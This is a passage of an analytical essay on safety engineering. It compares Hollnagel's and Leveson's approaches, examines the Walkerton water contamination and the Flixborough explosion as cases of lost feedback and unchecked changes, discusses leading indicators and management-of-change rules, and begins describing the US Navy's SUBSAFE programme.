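The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel disagrees more fundamentally with theories that treat adaptation mainly as a source of danger. In a 2014 book he contrasted "Safety-I", which tries to stop things going wrong, with "Safety-II", which tries to make sure things go right. *The Full Set* (Slater, 2025) describes Safety-II as treating human variability as a resource. People adjust to changing conditions, and these adjustments help explain why work usually succeeds.

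Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) divides work into functions. For each function, the analyst describes the inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, and how its performance normally varies. The analyst then looks for variations that could strengthen or cancel one another, because several ordinary variations can combine to cause an accident.

Some adaptations in the earlier cases support Hollnagel. The F-16 staff had a workaround for getting the helicopters' flight times, and the mechanic used a head lamp to see a part that was hard to reach. Rasmussen would have agreed in part, since he too regarded departures from procedure as normal.

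In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) rejects Safety-II as "a giant step backward". She calls Hollnagel's Safety-I a straw man because he attributes to engineers the belief that designers can foresee everything. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that many designs rely on operators to step in when equipment or software goes wrong. She agrees that flexibility and resilience matter but argues that designers must build them into the whole system. Leaving them to operators reminds her of industries that have many accidents and usually blame operators for them.

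The passages she quotes do make sweeping claims about engineers, and she says Hollnagel gives almost no examples or citations for them. But showing that he misdescribes engineers doesn't show how often adaptation prevents an accident. Finding that out would require counting the accidents people averted, which leave even fewer records than shortcuts do.

Leveson also disputes Hollnagel's claim that preventing accidents competes with productivity, arguing that prevention usually increases productivity because accidents are so disruptive. If that were true over short periods as well as long ones, cost pressure would push organisations towards safety and there would be much less drift to explain. Her view fits with Rasmussen's only if cutting back on prevention saves money at once and the cost of an accident comes later, as it did with the jackscrew.

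### Telling a safe adaptation from an unsafe one

Slater thinks the two methods complement each other, with STPA identifying the constraints and FRAM tracing how variations spread. Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about how to judge an adaptation before its outcome is known. Over northern Iraq, the AWACS controllers did not hand helicopters over to the zone controller, and the F-16 staff collected flight times. Both habits suited the people who had them and seemed to work. Studying everyday work, as Hollnagel recommends, would probably have revealed both, but judging them would still have required a standard. Leveson's constraint that fighter pilots must know about every friendly aircraft provides one. Collecting the flight times helped to satisfy that constraint, while failing to hand over the helicopters undermined it.

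How useful a constraint is depends on the knowledge behind it. At Moerdijk, a reviewer who shared the general belief that a runaway reaction was impossible would have had no reason to object to the new catalyst. On the MD-80, the constraint was clear, and mechanics could measure the wear in thousandths of an inch. But Dekker reports that nobody required them to record the readings and that the manufacturer had shown no interest in them. From a series of readings, an engineer could have estimated how fast the thread was wearing and whether it would last until the next test.

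## Walkerton's water: how a lost feedback channel hides danger

In May 2000, tap water in Walkerton, an Ontario farming town of 4,800 people, made more than 2,300 people ill and killed seven. A laboratory accurately measured the contamination. Unlike the wear readings that mechanics took on the MD-80, which nobody kept, these results were put in writing, but the laboratory sent them only to the manager of the waterworks, who hid them.

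In *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, O'Connor (2002), who led the public inquiry, traced the contamination to manure on a farm near Well 5, one of the town's three wells. The farmer had followed accepted practice. But Well 5 drew water from only five to eight metres down, through fractured rock that let bacteria from the surface reach it quickly. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 mm of rain fell. On 12 May or soon after, bacteria including *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can cause kidney failure, entered the water supply.

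The operators added chlorine at each well. Some chlorine should remain after reacting with whatever is in the water, and operators should measure this residual every day. A residual of zero means that contamination is using up all the chlorine. Frank Koebel, the foreman, visited Well 5 on 13 and 14 May, took no measurement, and made false entries on the daily sheet. O'Connor concludes that Koebel would almost certainly have found no residual if he had measured it on the 13th.

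On 17 May, A&L Canada Laboratories told Frank's brother Stan, the general manager, that samples taken two days earlier contained *E. coli*. By 19 May the local health unit was investigating an outbreak of bloody diarrhoea. Its staff phoned Stan Koebel twice that day and twice the next, and he led them to believe the water was safe. He was afraid they would discover that he had run another well without a chlorinator, although that well did not cause the outbreak. The health unit told residents to boil their water on 21 May and learned of the laboratory's results on 23 May.

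### Who learned of a bad result

Under Ontario's drinking-water guideline, a laboratory was supposed to report bad test results to the local office of the environment ministry, which would tell the local medical officer of health, who could advise people to boil their water. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation* recounts how the government closed its laboratories to routine municipal testing in 1996 as part of its budget cuts. Most towns then had to hire private laboratories, which had no legal duty to follow the guideline.

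| Period | Walkerton's laboratory | Who should have learned of a bad result, in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 1996 | A health ministry laboratory | The waterworks, the environment ministry and, through it, the medical officer |
| October 1996 to April 2000 | G.A.P. EnviroMicrobial Services | The same people, because G.A.P. chose to follow the guideline |
| From the end of April 2000 | A&L Canada Laboratories | The waterworks only |

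In May 2000, the medical officer still had the power to issue a warning, but he had lost the feedback channel he needed to know when to issue one. The ministry's local office was no longer getting the information it needed either.

For more than three years, Walkerton's feedback channel had depended on G.A.P.'s choice to follow the environment ministry's reporting guideline. The company's president had spent 22 years as a microbiologist at a ministry laboratory, which probably helps explain that choice. G.A.P. gave up routine testing in April 2000 because competitors were forcing it to cut costs. A&L was mainly an agricultural laboratory and had no microbiologist. Its manager did not know about the guideline, and he testified that even if he had known, he would have told only his client.

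Leveson draws the control structure before and after these changes, and many of the feedback loops in the first diagram are missing or ineffective in the second. But some feedback lasted longer than she suggests. O'Connor found that the health unit received many adverse test reports from Walkerton between 1995 and 1998, whereas Leveson writes that it received none after 1996.

The old route also did not always get bad results to the health units before 1996. In November 1995 Chuck Le Ber, a health ministry official, wrote to all 42 units to ask whether they were being told about bad results. Only six of the 21 that replied said the environment ministry was informing them as the guideline required.

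Even when a laboratory reported bad results, the warning could fail to reach the health unit. In April 2000, two samples taken from Walkerton's pipes on the same day contained coliforms, bacteria that can indicate surface contamination. This combination counted as unsafe under the guideline. According to the Walkerton Inquiry, a ministry officer mistook it for the milder category of "deteriorating" water, phoned the waterworks, and did not tell the health unit. The inquiry doubts that telling the health unit would have changed how the unit acted in May.

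### What each fault contributed

The missing laboratory report was one of three faults that kept people from learning about the contamination, and O'Connor estimated what difference correcting each would have made.

| Fault | Who lacked information | Likely effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Well 5 had no continuous monitors | The operators | No outbreak |
| Operators invented chlorine readings | The operators and anyone who relied on their records | A much smaller outbreak |
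| The laboratory told only its client | The medical officer and the ministry | 300 to 400 fewer illnesses, but probably no fewer deaths |

The weakness of Well 5 was already known when the ministry approved it in 1979. In 1994 the guideline began to require continuous monitoring of chlorine and cloudiness at wells that surface water could reach, but nobody reviewed existing approvals to find such wells. Inspectors visited Walkerton in 1991, 1995 and 1998 and treated Well 5 as secure each time. They could have seen their mistake from papers in the ministry's files, but the ministry had not told them to look there.

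The false chlorine readings went back more than 20 years. The operators thought the untreated water was safe and often drank it themselves. An invented reading can do more harm than a blank, because an inspector who sees a blank can tell that nobody took the measurement.

The lost laboratory report therefore accounts for perhaps 13 to 17% of the illnesses. It is the case's clearest example of a broken feedback channel, but it does not support the claim that private testing killed seven people. O'Connor took no position on whether the government should have privatised the laboratories, but he blamed it for doing so without making notification compulsory, which was a failure to evaluate a planned change.

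### Why silence looks like safety

Like the thermostat with the stuck sensor, a controller that loses its feedback keeps acting on its last process model. If the controller is a person, nothing prompts them to doubt that model, because no feedback contradicts it.

In January 1997, John Tooley, a supervisor in the environment ministry's Belleville office, wrote to a ministry lawyer that reports of poor and unsafe water had "dropped dramatically" since the government laboratories stopped testing. He concluded that most private laboratories were not reporting, though someone who saw only the number of reports could have concluded that Ontario's water was getting better.

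In 1998 an inspector asked Philip Bye, who supervised the office responsible for Walkerton, to issue a legal order requiring the town to take enough water samples. Bye declined. One of the reasons he gave the inquiry was that nobody had called him about problems in Walkerton that autumn. But in March 1997 one of his own officers had checked four private laboratories for him and found that two were not reporting bad results to the ministry. Walkerton's laboratory did report them at the time, so the lack of calls was some evidence that its tests had not found problems. It would have been very little evidence for a town that used one of the two laboratories that didn't report.

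We can calculate how strongly a lack of reports suggests that water is safe. Suppose a medical officer is responsible for 40 towns, each with a one-in-ten chance of a bad result in any month, and does not know which laboratories report.

| Share of laboratories that report | Expected calls a month | Chance that a silent town had a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | None |
| Half | 2 | 1 in 19 |
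| None | 0 | 1 in 10 |

The water is equally bad in every row, but as the channel fails, the calls stop and the officer appears to have less to worry about.

One remedy is to require laboratories to send every result, good or bad, on a fixed schedule, so that a missing report becomes a warning. Making a lit bulb mean "safe" on Leveson's interlock applies the same idea. The Herald's standing orders did the opposite by requiring the captain to take silence as good news.

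Adding more channels helps less if they all depend on the same person. The waterworks' commissioners, the health unit and the environment ministry all relied on Stan Koebel for information about the water. On 20 May he told the health unit that he was measuring chlorine in the pipes, which reassured its staff. But he had been flushing the system and adding extra chlorine since the previous day, so the readings did not show what people had been drinking a week earlier.

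### Why people do not report

A&L did not report because it did not know that it should. Another company, Lakefield Research, knew about the guideline but decided after much discussion to put client confidentiality first, because an international laboratory standard required confidentiality and no law required it to report. In July 1997 a ministry manager wrote to Lakefield and six other laboratories in one county, asking them to send bad results to the health unit. None replied, but Lakefield began notifying the ministry. The manager did not contact the health units in the other counties he was responsible for, one of which included Walkerton.

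Stan Koebel had a personal reason to stay silent, because the truth would have exposed his misconduct. Anyone designing a reporting system should expect this and provide a route around the person with the most to hide. But in June 1998 an Ontario government committee drafted a revised guideline under which the laboratory would tell only the owner of the waterworks, who would then tell the medical officer. The government had not adopted it by May 2000, but in Walkerton it would have sent official reports through Koebel's organisation.

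One of Koebel's employees, Robert McKay, did report that samples from the town's water had failed, in an anonymous call to the ministry's emergency centre on 20 May. The centre checked by calling Koebel, who gave the impression that the only bad samples came from a construction site. Anonymity may have protected McKay from his employer, but it did not help the centre get an answer from anyone other than Koebel.

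People may also stop reporting if nothing seems to happen when they do. Between January and April 2000, the ministry received five reports of coliforms in Walkerton's water. It did nothing about the first and phoned the waterworks about the others.

Rewards can make this worse. Suppose a company gives a bonus to whichever of its two sites reports fewer incidents. The first site has 20 incidents and reports 18 of them. The second has 30 and reports nine, so it wins. To win next year, managers at the first site could prevent more than half of their incidents, which would be slow and expensive, or they could let staff know that reports are unwelcome. Even if managers say nothing, workers who would share the bonus have a reason not to report an incident that could lose it for everyone. The example shows that such a bonus rewards hiding incidents, but not how many people would hide them.

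An accurate count can also measure the wrong danger. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) cites BP's report on major incidents at its Grangemouth site, which warned that focusing on injuries to individual workers may give industries a false sense of security. A chemical plant can have few falls and cut fingers while its pressure gauges are failing.

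### Choosing what to watch

A leading indicator shows, before an accident, that risk is rising. Companies have mostly looked for indicators that would work across a whole industry, such as maintenance backlogs or the number of small leaks. Leveson argues that decades of this effort have produced little progress, and that each system needs its own indicators.

The chemical plant at Bhopal, India, which released a deadly gas in 1984, illustrates her point. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool and an alarm to warn of rising temperature. When the plant stopped using the refrigeration, probably to save money, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. A general checklist might have recorded that the alarm was present, but only someone who knew why the original threshold had been chosen would have recognised the change as a warning.

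Her alternative is to monitor the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. For each control, the analyst lists what must be true for it to work and how that could stop being true, then chooses a sign that would reveal the failure and names a person who must act on it. Naming someone matters because a warning has no effect by itself. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the accident described most of the practices that led to it, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them.

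Analysts cannot monitor everything, so they have to choose. Leveson distrusts the probability estimates behind the common practice of dropping whatever seems improbable. The assumed rate of a dangerous event with the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was one in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times that rate. She also cites psychological research showing that people judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily imagine how it would happen, and that they tend to overlook slow, cumulative causes, which include drift. She therefore prefers to ask whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could fail, before asking how likely it is to fail.

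### One assumption from start to finish

The medical officer's power to issue a warning depended on an assumption about laboratories. Leveson's steps might have turned it into an indicator like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Control | The medical officer tells residents to boil their water |
| Assumption | Any laboratory that tests the town's water reports bad results at once, and the reports reach the medical officer |
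| How it could fail | The town hires a laboratory that does not know the guideline or puts confidentiality first, or a ministry officer fails to pass a report on |
| Sign | The health unit has not received a scheduled result, good or bad, within two days of the laboratory's test |
| Who acts | A named member of the health unit calls the laboratory that day and tells the medical officer if the result is still missing |

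The first Walkerton samples that A&L tested for bacteria were taken on 1 May. With this indicator, the health unit would have noticed a missing result by about 5 May, a week before the bacteria probably entered the system. Even if the laboratory had refused to share its results, the medical officer would have known that he had no information about Walkerton's water and could have pressed the town or the ministry for it.

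Le Ber had picked out this assumption in 1995, before the outbreak made it easy to see. His survey of health units in effect measured the indicator, and the result was bad before the government closed its laboratories to municipal testing. Nobody repeated the survey afterwards. Le Ber kept raising the problem, and in August 1997 the health minister wrote to the environment minister, Norman Sterling, asking for a law or an assurance that medical officers would hear of bad results. Sterling replied that the guideline already dealt with the matter, but later testified that he had not read it.

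Ontario therefore lacked what the last row of the table describes. Le Ber could measure the failure and complain about it, but the people who could correct it had no obligation to respond. The government made notification compulsory in August 2000, three months after the outbreak.

The example also shows how much the analyst's choice of assumptions matters. A perfect indicator for laboratory reports would have prevented a few hundred illnesses, but an indicator for the assumption that Well 5 was safe from surface water could have prevented the outbreak, if it had led the ministry to require continuous monitors. The five reports of coliforms early in 2000 were a possible sign that this assumption was wrong, since three concerned Well 5 and all five concerned water that the operators had supposedly treated. But nobody had written the assumption down, and the officers who received the reports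 did not know the well's history.

### A trial on British roads

In *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this method to road safety in the United Kingdom. They listed the organisations and people who influence it, from the Department for Transport to ambulance crews, and drew the control actions and feedback between them. For each connection, they asked whether the information or instruction was available when needed, whether it arrived in time, whether it was accurate, who had the authority to issue or change it, and within what limits people could rely on it.

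One of their examples is eCall, which automatically calls the emergency services after a car crash. The emergency services assume that it will be available whenever a serious enough collision occurs. The proposed indicators, which a manager at the emergency call centre would watch, are the share of such crashes in which the car's data arrived successfully and the rate of errors in processing it. In another example, a road authority assumes that somebody will deal with the faults its inspectors find. The indicator is the share of faults resolved on time. If that share is too low, the response includes escalating overdue work and publishing notices.

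The researchers also compared their control structure with the European Union's eight road safety indicators, which include speed, seat belts and drink-driving. Many of the structure's connections fitted none of these, so they proposed eight more categories that would have been useful in Ontario, including the reliability of accident data and whether anyone had acted on audits.

The study demonstrates its method unevenly. The method calls for a threshold at which each indicator should trigger action, but the worked examples give none. Some of the responses also do not match the failure. For example, training the staff who answer emergency calls will not repair a car's faulty transmitter, and crash cushions at roadworks may soften a collision but will not correct warning signs that show the wrong message.

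The study provides no evidence that the indicators predict deaths or injuries, because the researchers did not collect readings and compare them with later casualties. They conclude that continuous monitoring is essential, but they have shown only that people can draw up a list of indicators for a national road system. Leveson's own case has the same selection problem as much of the evidence for drift, because it rests largely on accidents in which investigators found warning signs afterwards. She writes that major accidents always have warning signs, but concedes that some signs may be recognisable only in hindsight.

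Water systems would be a good place to test whether indicators predict danger. Each month, researchers could record whether several hundred towns' laboratory results reached the health unit on time and whether operators' chlorine records agreed with independent measurements. They could then see whether towns that did poorly on these indicators later had more *E. coli* in their treated water. Contaminated samples are common enough to use as the outcome, while outbreaks are too rare. The researchers would have to collect those samples themselves, because the towns with the worst reporting might otherwise appear to have the cleanest water.

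The number of indicators is another difficulty. El Badaoui and colleagues describe an earlier method, EWaSAP, which adds a search for warning signs to STPA. When its developers tried it at a drinking-water treatment works, it produced so many signs that managing them became a problem. El Badaoui and colleagues also expect large numbers of indicators and leave how to prioritise them to future work. Until someone works that out, a long list of indicators could fail in the way the Walkerton reports did in early 2000, when the people who received them did little more than make a phone call.

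## Flixborough and after: checking changes before they are made

Ontario closed its laboratories to municipal testing without anyone having to check first who relied on their reports. The chemical industry learned to make this kind of check after an explosion at Flixborough, in the east of England, on Saturday 1 June 1974. The explosion killed 28 people at a works where the company Nypro made an ingredient of nylon, and it damaged 1,821 houses. Many more people would have been on the site on a working day. The Court of Inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), traced the explosion to a temporary pipe that Nypro's staff had fitted two months earlier.

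### A pipe drawn in chalk

The plant heated cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, to 155°C at a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². The liquid flowed by gravity through six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before. On the evening of 27 March, staff found Reactor 5 leaking, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long. Those at a meeting that day decided to remove the reactor, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a pipe, and restart the plant.

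The people at the meeting treated the connection as routine plumbing and did not notice that its two ends would be at different heights. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Staff welded three lengths of this pipe into a dog-leg and bolted the assembly between two bellows, flexible sections that allow pipework to expand.

They calculated that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size could hold the pressure. But the pipe was a dog-leg, so the pressure pushed on its two ends along different lines, with a force of about 38 tonnes. This tended to turn the whole assembly and strain the bellows sideways, which they were not designed to withstand. Nobody calculated these forces, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which explained with diagrams that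 two bellows out of line need proper support. The pipe rested on scaffold poles adequate only for holding it during assembly.

Before restarting, staff tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm². The British Standard called for a test at more than 11 kg/cm². The Court thought a test at that pressure would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster. The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April.

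The by-pass also made a harmless habit dangerous. During start-up, at least one control-room technician used to let the pressure rise a little above normal before releasing the excess. The original plant could tolerate this because its safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm² (about 10.8 bar). According to The Chemical Engineer (2024), the by-pass bellows were likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, before those valves opened. Like the controllers over northern Iraq, the technicians were following a practice that suited an earlier arrangement. The Court refused to blame them. Nobody knows exactly what the last shift did, because the explosion killed all 18 people in the control room and destroyed the records. Some experts thought that a smaller pipe had burst first, but the Court found the sequence of events they proposed far too improbable.

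Rasmussen counted Flixborough among his examples of migration towards accident. The Court found that the wish to resume production led people to overlook the hazards, though it was satisfied that nobody knowingly took a risk. But a meeting approved the dangerous change and staff carried it out in four days, so Flixborough is a poor example of gradual drift. Everyone also knew in advance when the plant would restart, which makes the accident a good argument for checking planned changes.

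### From proposal to expiry

The Court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. Such lessons led to management of change, a procedure that requires companies to evaluate the safety of a planned change before making it. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, notes that few people appreciated the idea in 1974.

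The United States made checking changes in advance a legal requirement when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 1992) issued a rule for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. It exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, so swapping a worn valve for an identical one needs no review. Replacing a steel valve with a brass one does need evaluation, according to OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*.

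The rule's steps would have raised awkward questions about the by-pass:

| Step | What the US rule requires | Question for Nypro |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the change | Review anything that is not a replacement in kind | Does a bent 20-inch pipe meet the specification for what it replaces? |
| Evaluate it | Consider the technical basis and the effect on safety and health | What forces will act on the bellows, and why did Reactor 5 crack? |
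| Limit it | Consider how long the change is needed | When will the pipe come out? |
| Authorise it | Consider who must approve it | Who is qualified to approve it? |
| Prepare people | Train the affected staff and update procedures and plant information | Must technicians now keep the pressure lower during start-up? |
| Check before start-up | For significant modifications, confirm that the construction matches the design | Where is the design? |

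An expiry date matters because people accept things in a temporary arrangement that they would question in a permanent one. The US rule requires companies to consider the time period but does not specify what happens when it ends. A sound procedure would make the approval lapse, so that staff had to remove the change or submit it for a new review. Otherwise a temporary pipe can stay in place for years, just as old NASA waivers stayed in force although nobody had reviewed them for a decade. Nypro's staff insulated the by-pass after the restart and often walked past it, but nobody inspected it closely. One witness noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure.

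The evaluation is limited by the reviewer's knowledge of the assumptions behind the original design. *Practical Implementation of System Safety Approaches and STAMP* (Crowley, 2017) describes the Global Producer III, a tanker that its owners converted into a floating oil-production vessel. The vent had been safe on the tanker because a tanker is normally moving when it releases gas, which keeps air flowing across the deck. The converted ship stayed in one place, and on an unusually still day, gas heavier than air sank from the vent to the production deck and caught fire. The vent was unchanged, so someone who reviewed only the new equipment could easily have missed the hazard.

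### What the law requires

Under the US rule, a company must also analyse the hazards of each process and have a team "update and revalidate" the analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. The team must include someone with experience of that process. This five-yearly review comes close to Leveson's re-analysis, but a team can update an analysis without questioning its assumptions. OSHA's guidance advises teams to record their assumptions and keep them for the next analysis, but companies need not follow it. Companies must also audit their own compliance every three years, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Unmask Myriad Mistakes*.

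The main law in the European Union is the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town near which a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. According to *Towards Dynamic Safety Control Structures in STAMP to Manage Safety-Critical Industrial Establishments* (Simone, Nakhal Akel and colleagues, 2025), a company planning a change that could affect the danger of a major accident must first notify the authorities, review its safety report, accident prevention policy and safety management system, and wait for the authorities to approve the report. It must also update the report at least every five years, even if it has changed nothing.

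The European procedure requires an outsider to review a proposed change before it is made, whereas the US rule lets each company decide who must authorise it. At Flixborough, an outside reviewer might not have understood bellows any better than Nypro's managers did, but would probably have asked for a drawing.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had its own accident rule since 1996, which protects the public as well as workers. It requires the same revalidation every five years, but its newer provisions have changed with each administration. The agency added requirements in 2017, withdrew many of them in 2019 before most had taken effect, and restored and expanded them in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes to remove or weaken many of them again. It does not propose to alter management of change or the five-yearly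 revalidation.

The 2024 rule requires some companies to hire independent auditors, and Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* gives the compliance date as 10 May 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, the EPA has proposed either dropping this requirement or keeping it only for sites with at least two reportable accidents in five years, and then only for ten years. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule before the end of the year.

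To justify the proposal, the agency points out that reportable accidents fell by 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 requirements applied. This suggests that the older rules were compatible with improvement, but without a comparison with similar plants outside the rules, it does not show that the rules caused the fall. The total is also a poor measure of the risk of rare catastrophes, which would hardly change it. The agency wants to cut requirements for which no specific data show a reduction in accidents, but few safety procedures of any kind, including management of change, could easily pass that test.

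### Changes nobody proposes

Procedures for checking changes begin when somebody intends to make one. Simone and colleagues' table of what triggers each Seveso duty lists the "will to modify" the site as the trigger for notifying the authorities. The procedures can therefore miss changes that nobody formally decides to make, such as when people stop looking at a warning light. Crowley gives an example from oil production, where the mixture coming out of a well changes over the years and can take the equipment outside the range its designers assessed.

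In November 1998 a storm cut power to a refinery at Anacortes, in Washington State, and left a large drum of hot, half-processed oil that operators could not cool in the usual way. The next day workers opened the drum, believing it had cooled enough, and the oil poured out and ignited, killing six people. The refinery had not modified anything, but the workers were improvising on a process in a state their normal procedure did not cover. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, used the case in a 2001 bulletin to argue that management of change should cover abnormal conditions as well as new equipment.

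The US rule has one provision that might catch slower changes. Companies must keep their operating procedures in line with current practice and certify every year that the procedures are accurate. But this could also make drift official. If workers have stopped doing a check, the easiest way to make the document accurate is to delete the check, and the standard then moves with the practice, as it did at Alaska Airlines. The certification protects people only if someone evaluates each mismatch as a possible hazard before deciding whether to correct the document or the practice.

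For unplanned changes, Leveson would rely on her assumption-based indicators. She writes that counting leaks would not have revealed the rising risk before the process industry's major accidents of recent decades, but checking for changes in the catalyst's composition might have done so at Moerdijk.

### Changes to people

Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in 1974, and the company had not replaced him. The man coordinating his department in the meantime had an electrical background, and the general works manager and managing director were chemical engineers. Nobody on the site had both the knowledge to see the problem with the pipe and the authority to stop the restart.

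Nypro knew that its engineering department was weak and had called in an adviser, Mr Hughes, from the National Coal Board, which owned 45% of the company. Staff could phone him with problems, but nobody phoned him about the by-pass. He told the Court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors and finding the cause of the crack first. The Court thought this delay would have given people time to recognise at least some of the by-pass's problems. AIChE's *Flixborough Case History* adds that the vacancy increased the workload of the remaining staff, and that management apparently did not realise how this affected them.

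Losing the engineer affected the plant's safety, just as losing a valve would have. The list in the US rule still does not include staffing or reorganisation, although a company that cuts jobs may have to review the procedures it changes as a result. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not properly assessed how changes to its staff and organisation affected safety. On the day of the accident, one control-room operator was running three process units, including the one starting up. The Board recommended that OSHA require a review of organisational changes that could affect process safety.

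Such a review can be simple. Before someone leaves a post, a manager could list the safety decisions that person makes or can veto, and name a qualified person to take over each one. At Flixborough, the list would have included approving modifications to pressurised pipework, with Hughes named to take over that decision.

### Changes that combine

A reviewer normally asks whether one change is safe in the plant as it stands. Several changes can each pass this test and still be dangerous together. For example, a plant's relief system might handle 100 tonnes of gas an hour, and the worst emergency might produce 70. Three projects would each add 12 tonnes to that load. Each reviewer, working from the same documents, calculates a total of 82 and approves the project. Once all three are finished, the worst emergency would produce 106 tonnes an hour, more than the system can handle.

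The US rule partly prevents this by requiring companies to update their plant information after each change. The third reviewer then starts from 94 and sees the problem, but nobody sees it if the reviews overlap or an update is late.

Changes that interact are harder to find than changes that simply add up. At Bhopal, shutting off the refrigeration and raising the alarm temperature were different kinds of change, and together they removed both the cooling and the warning that it was needed. A plant that makes 100 changes between two hazard analyses has 4,950 pairs of changes (100 × 99 / 2) that might interact in this way, not counting groups of three or more. Nobody can review them all separately, so it is more practical to analyse the whole process again with every change in place. This is the best argument for the five-yearly revalidation, although a dangerous combination could still exist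 for almost five years before the team meets.

At Flixborough, one change led to another. Staff had dealt with an earlier small leak by spraying cooling water onto the outside of the reactor. The water contained nitrates, which eventually cracked the steel. The crack led to the by-pass, which Nypro's staff designed while the key engineering post was vacant, and the by-pass made the start-up habit dangerous. The by-pass was unsafe even without the other changes, so this is not a case of harmless changes adding up to a disaster. But a review of the spray might have prevented the crack if the reviewer had known what nitrates do to steel, which Nypro's management did not know.

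### Evidence that checking works

In 2012 the economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a study of how safety inspections affect ordinary workplace injuries. California's regulator had chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

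Because inspections were assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence than a fall in the national accident count. It shows that an outside check can change what employers do at a bearable cost, but not that inspections prevent explosions. BP's experience at Grangemouth is a warning against judging the risk of explosions by injury figures.

How well inspections work also depends on what inspectors look at. At Moerdijk, according to Leveson, Dutch regulators checked each year that Shell had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. They either did not notice or did not react when Shell departed from its own safety management system. At Texas City, audits found serious risks, but no one corrected them.

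Better analysis might help reviewers find more of the important faults. Leveson describes an unusually careful comparison of STPA with the older HAZOP method, on a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team analysed the design before the plant opened and produced 436 actions, but missed a fault that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The design did not cut off a supply of gas when one part of the process shut down. An STPA team later found the fault with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. It worked from the same kind of design information and did not know about the fire.

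The two teams did not know the outcome, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The plant was a useful test case because it had suffered an incident that the HAZOP had missed, so on that incident STPA could only match HAZOP or do better. A random sample of plants would also reveal the faults that HAZOP finds and STPA misses. The result is a good reason to try STPA on major modifications, especially those involving software, but not a reason to assume that it would do better on a bent pipe like the one at Flixborough. Many competent engineers could have found that fault with any method, or by reading the manufacturer's guide.

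None of this evidence directly tests management of change. Researchers could test it by comparing similar sites before and after they tightened their reviews, and counting how many modifications had to be corrected after start-up. This would produce results much sooner than counting explosions.

### The price of a review

If a site makes 500 changes a year and each review takes four staff hours, the reviews take 2,000 hours a year, or about one full-time job. That is not much for a large refinery, but the delay may matter more than the wages. When approval takes weeks, people have a reason to call a change a replacement in kind, or to make it first and do the paperwork afterwards. Leveson says that companies too often skip their procedures or apply them without rigour. Adding more forms would probably make this worse.

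The Court of Inquiry suggested a better way to reduce the pressure, which was to design and maintain plants so that managers seldom have to decide whether to shut down, and have as few conflicting priorities as possible when they do. A company could also sort changes by how much harm they could do, approving minor ones the same day and reserving a full analysis for those that affect pressure, chemistry or a safety device. The sorting is itself a safety decision, since the people at Nypro's meeting would have classed the by-pass as minor.

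Leveson responds to the complaint about cost by arguing that re-analysis need not start from nothing. If the first analysts record their assumptions and link each one to the parts of the design that rely on it, a later reviewer can look up which assumptions a change affects and redo only that part of the analysis. This is plausible for a new plant. At an old one, somebody must first reconstruct the assumptions, which could take longer than the original analysis. Designers also rarely write down what seems too obvious to mention, such as that a tanker moves, so any list will miss some assumptions.

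Recording an assumption also achieves nothing unless somebody reads it. The most important assumption at Flixborough, that bellows out of line would have proper support, was already printed in the manufacturer's guide, and Nypro could have checked it in a few minutes.

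## SUBSAFE: auditing the whole structure on a schedule

At Flixborough, nobody had the job of consulting the bellows guide. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, requires people to be able to prove, throughout a submarine's service life, that they followed the technical requirements. Auditors check the organisations doing the work every two years. The Navy created the programme after its nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard.

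The exact cause of the sinking is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction. A pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. When the crew tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks, ice probably blocked the air pipes.

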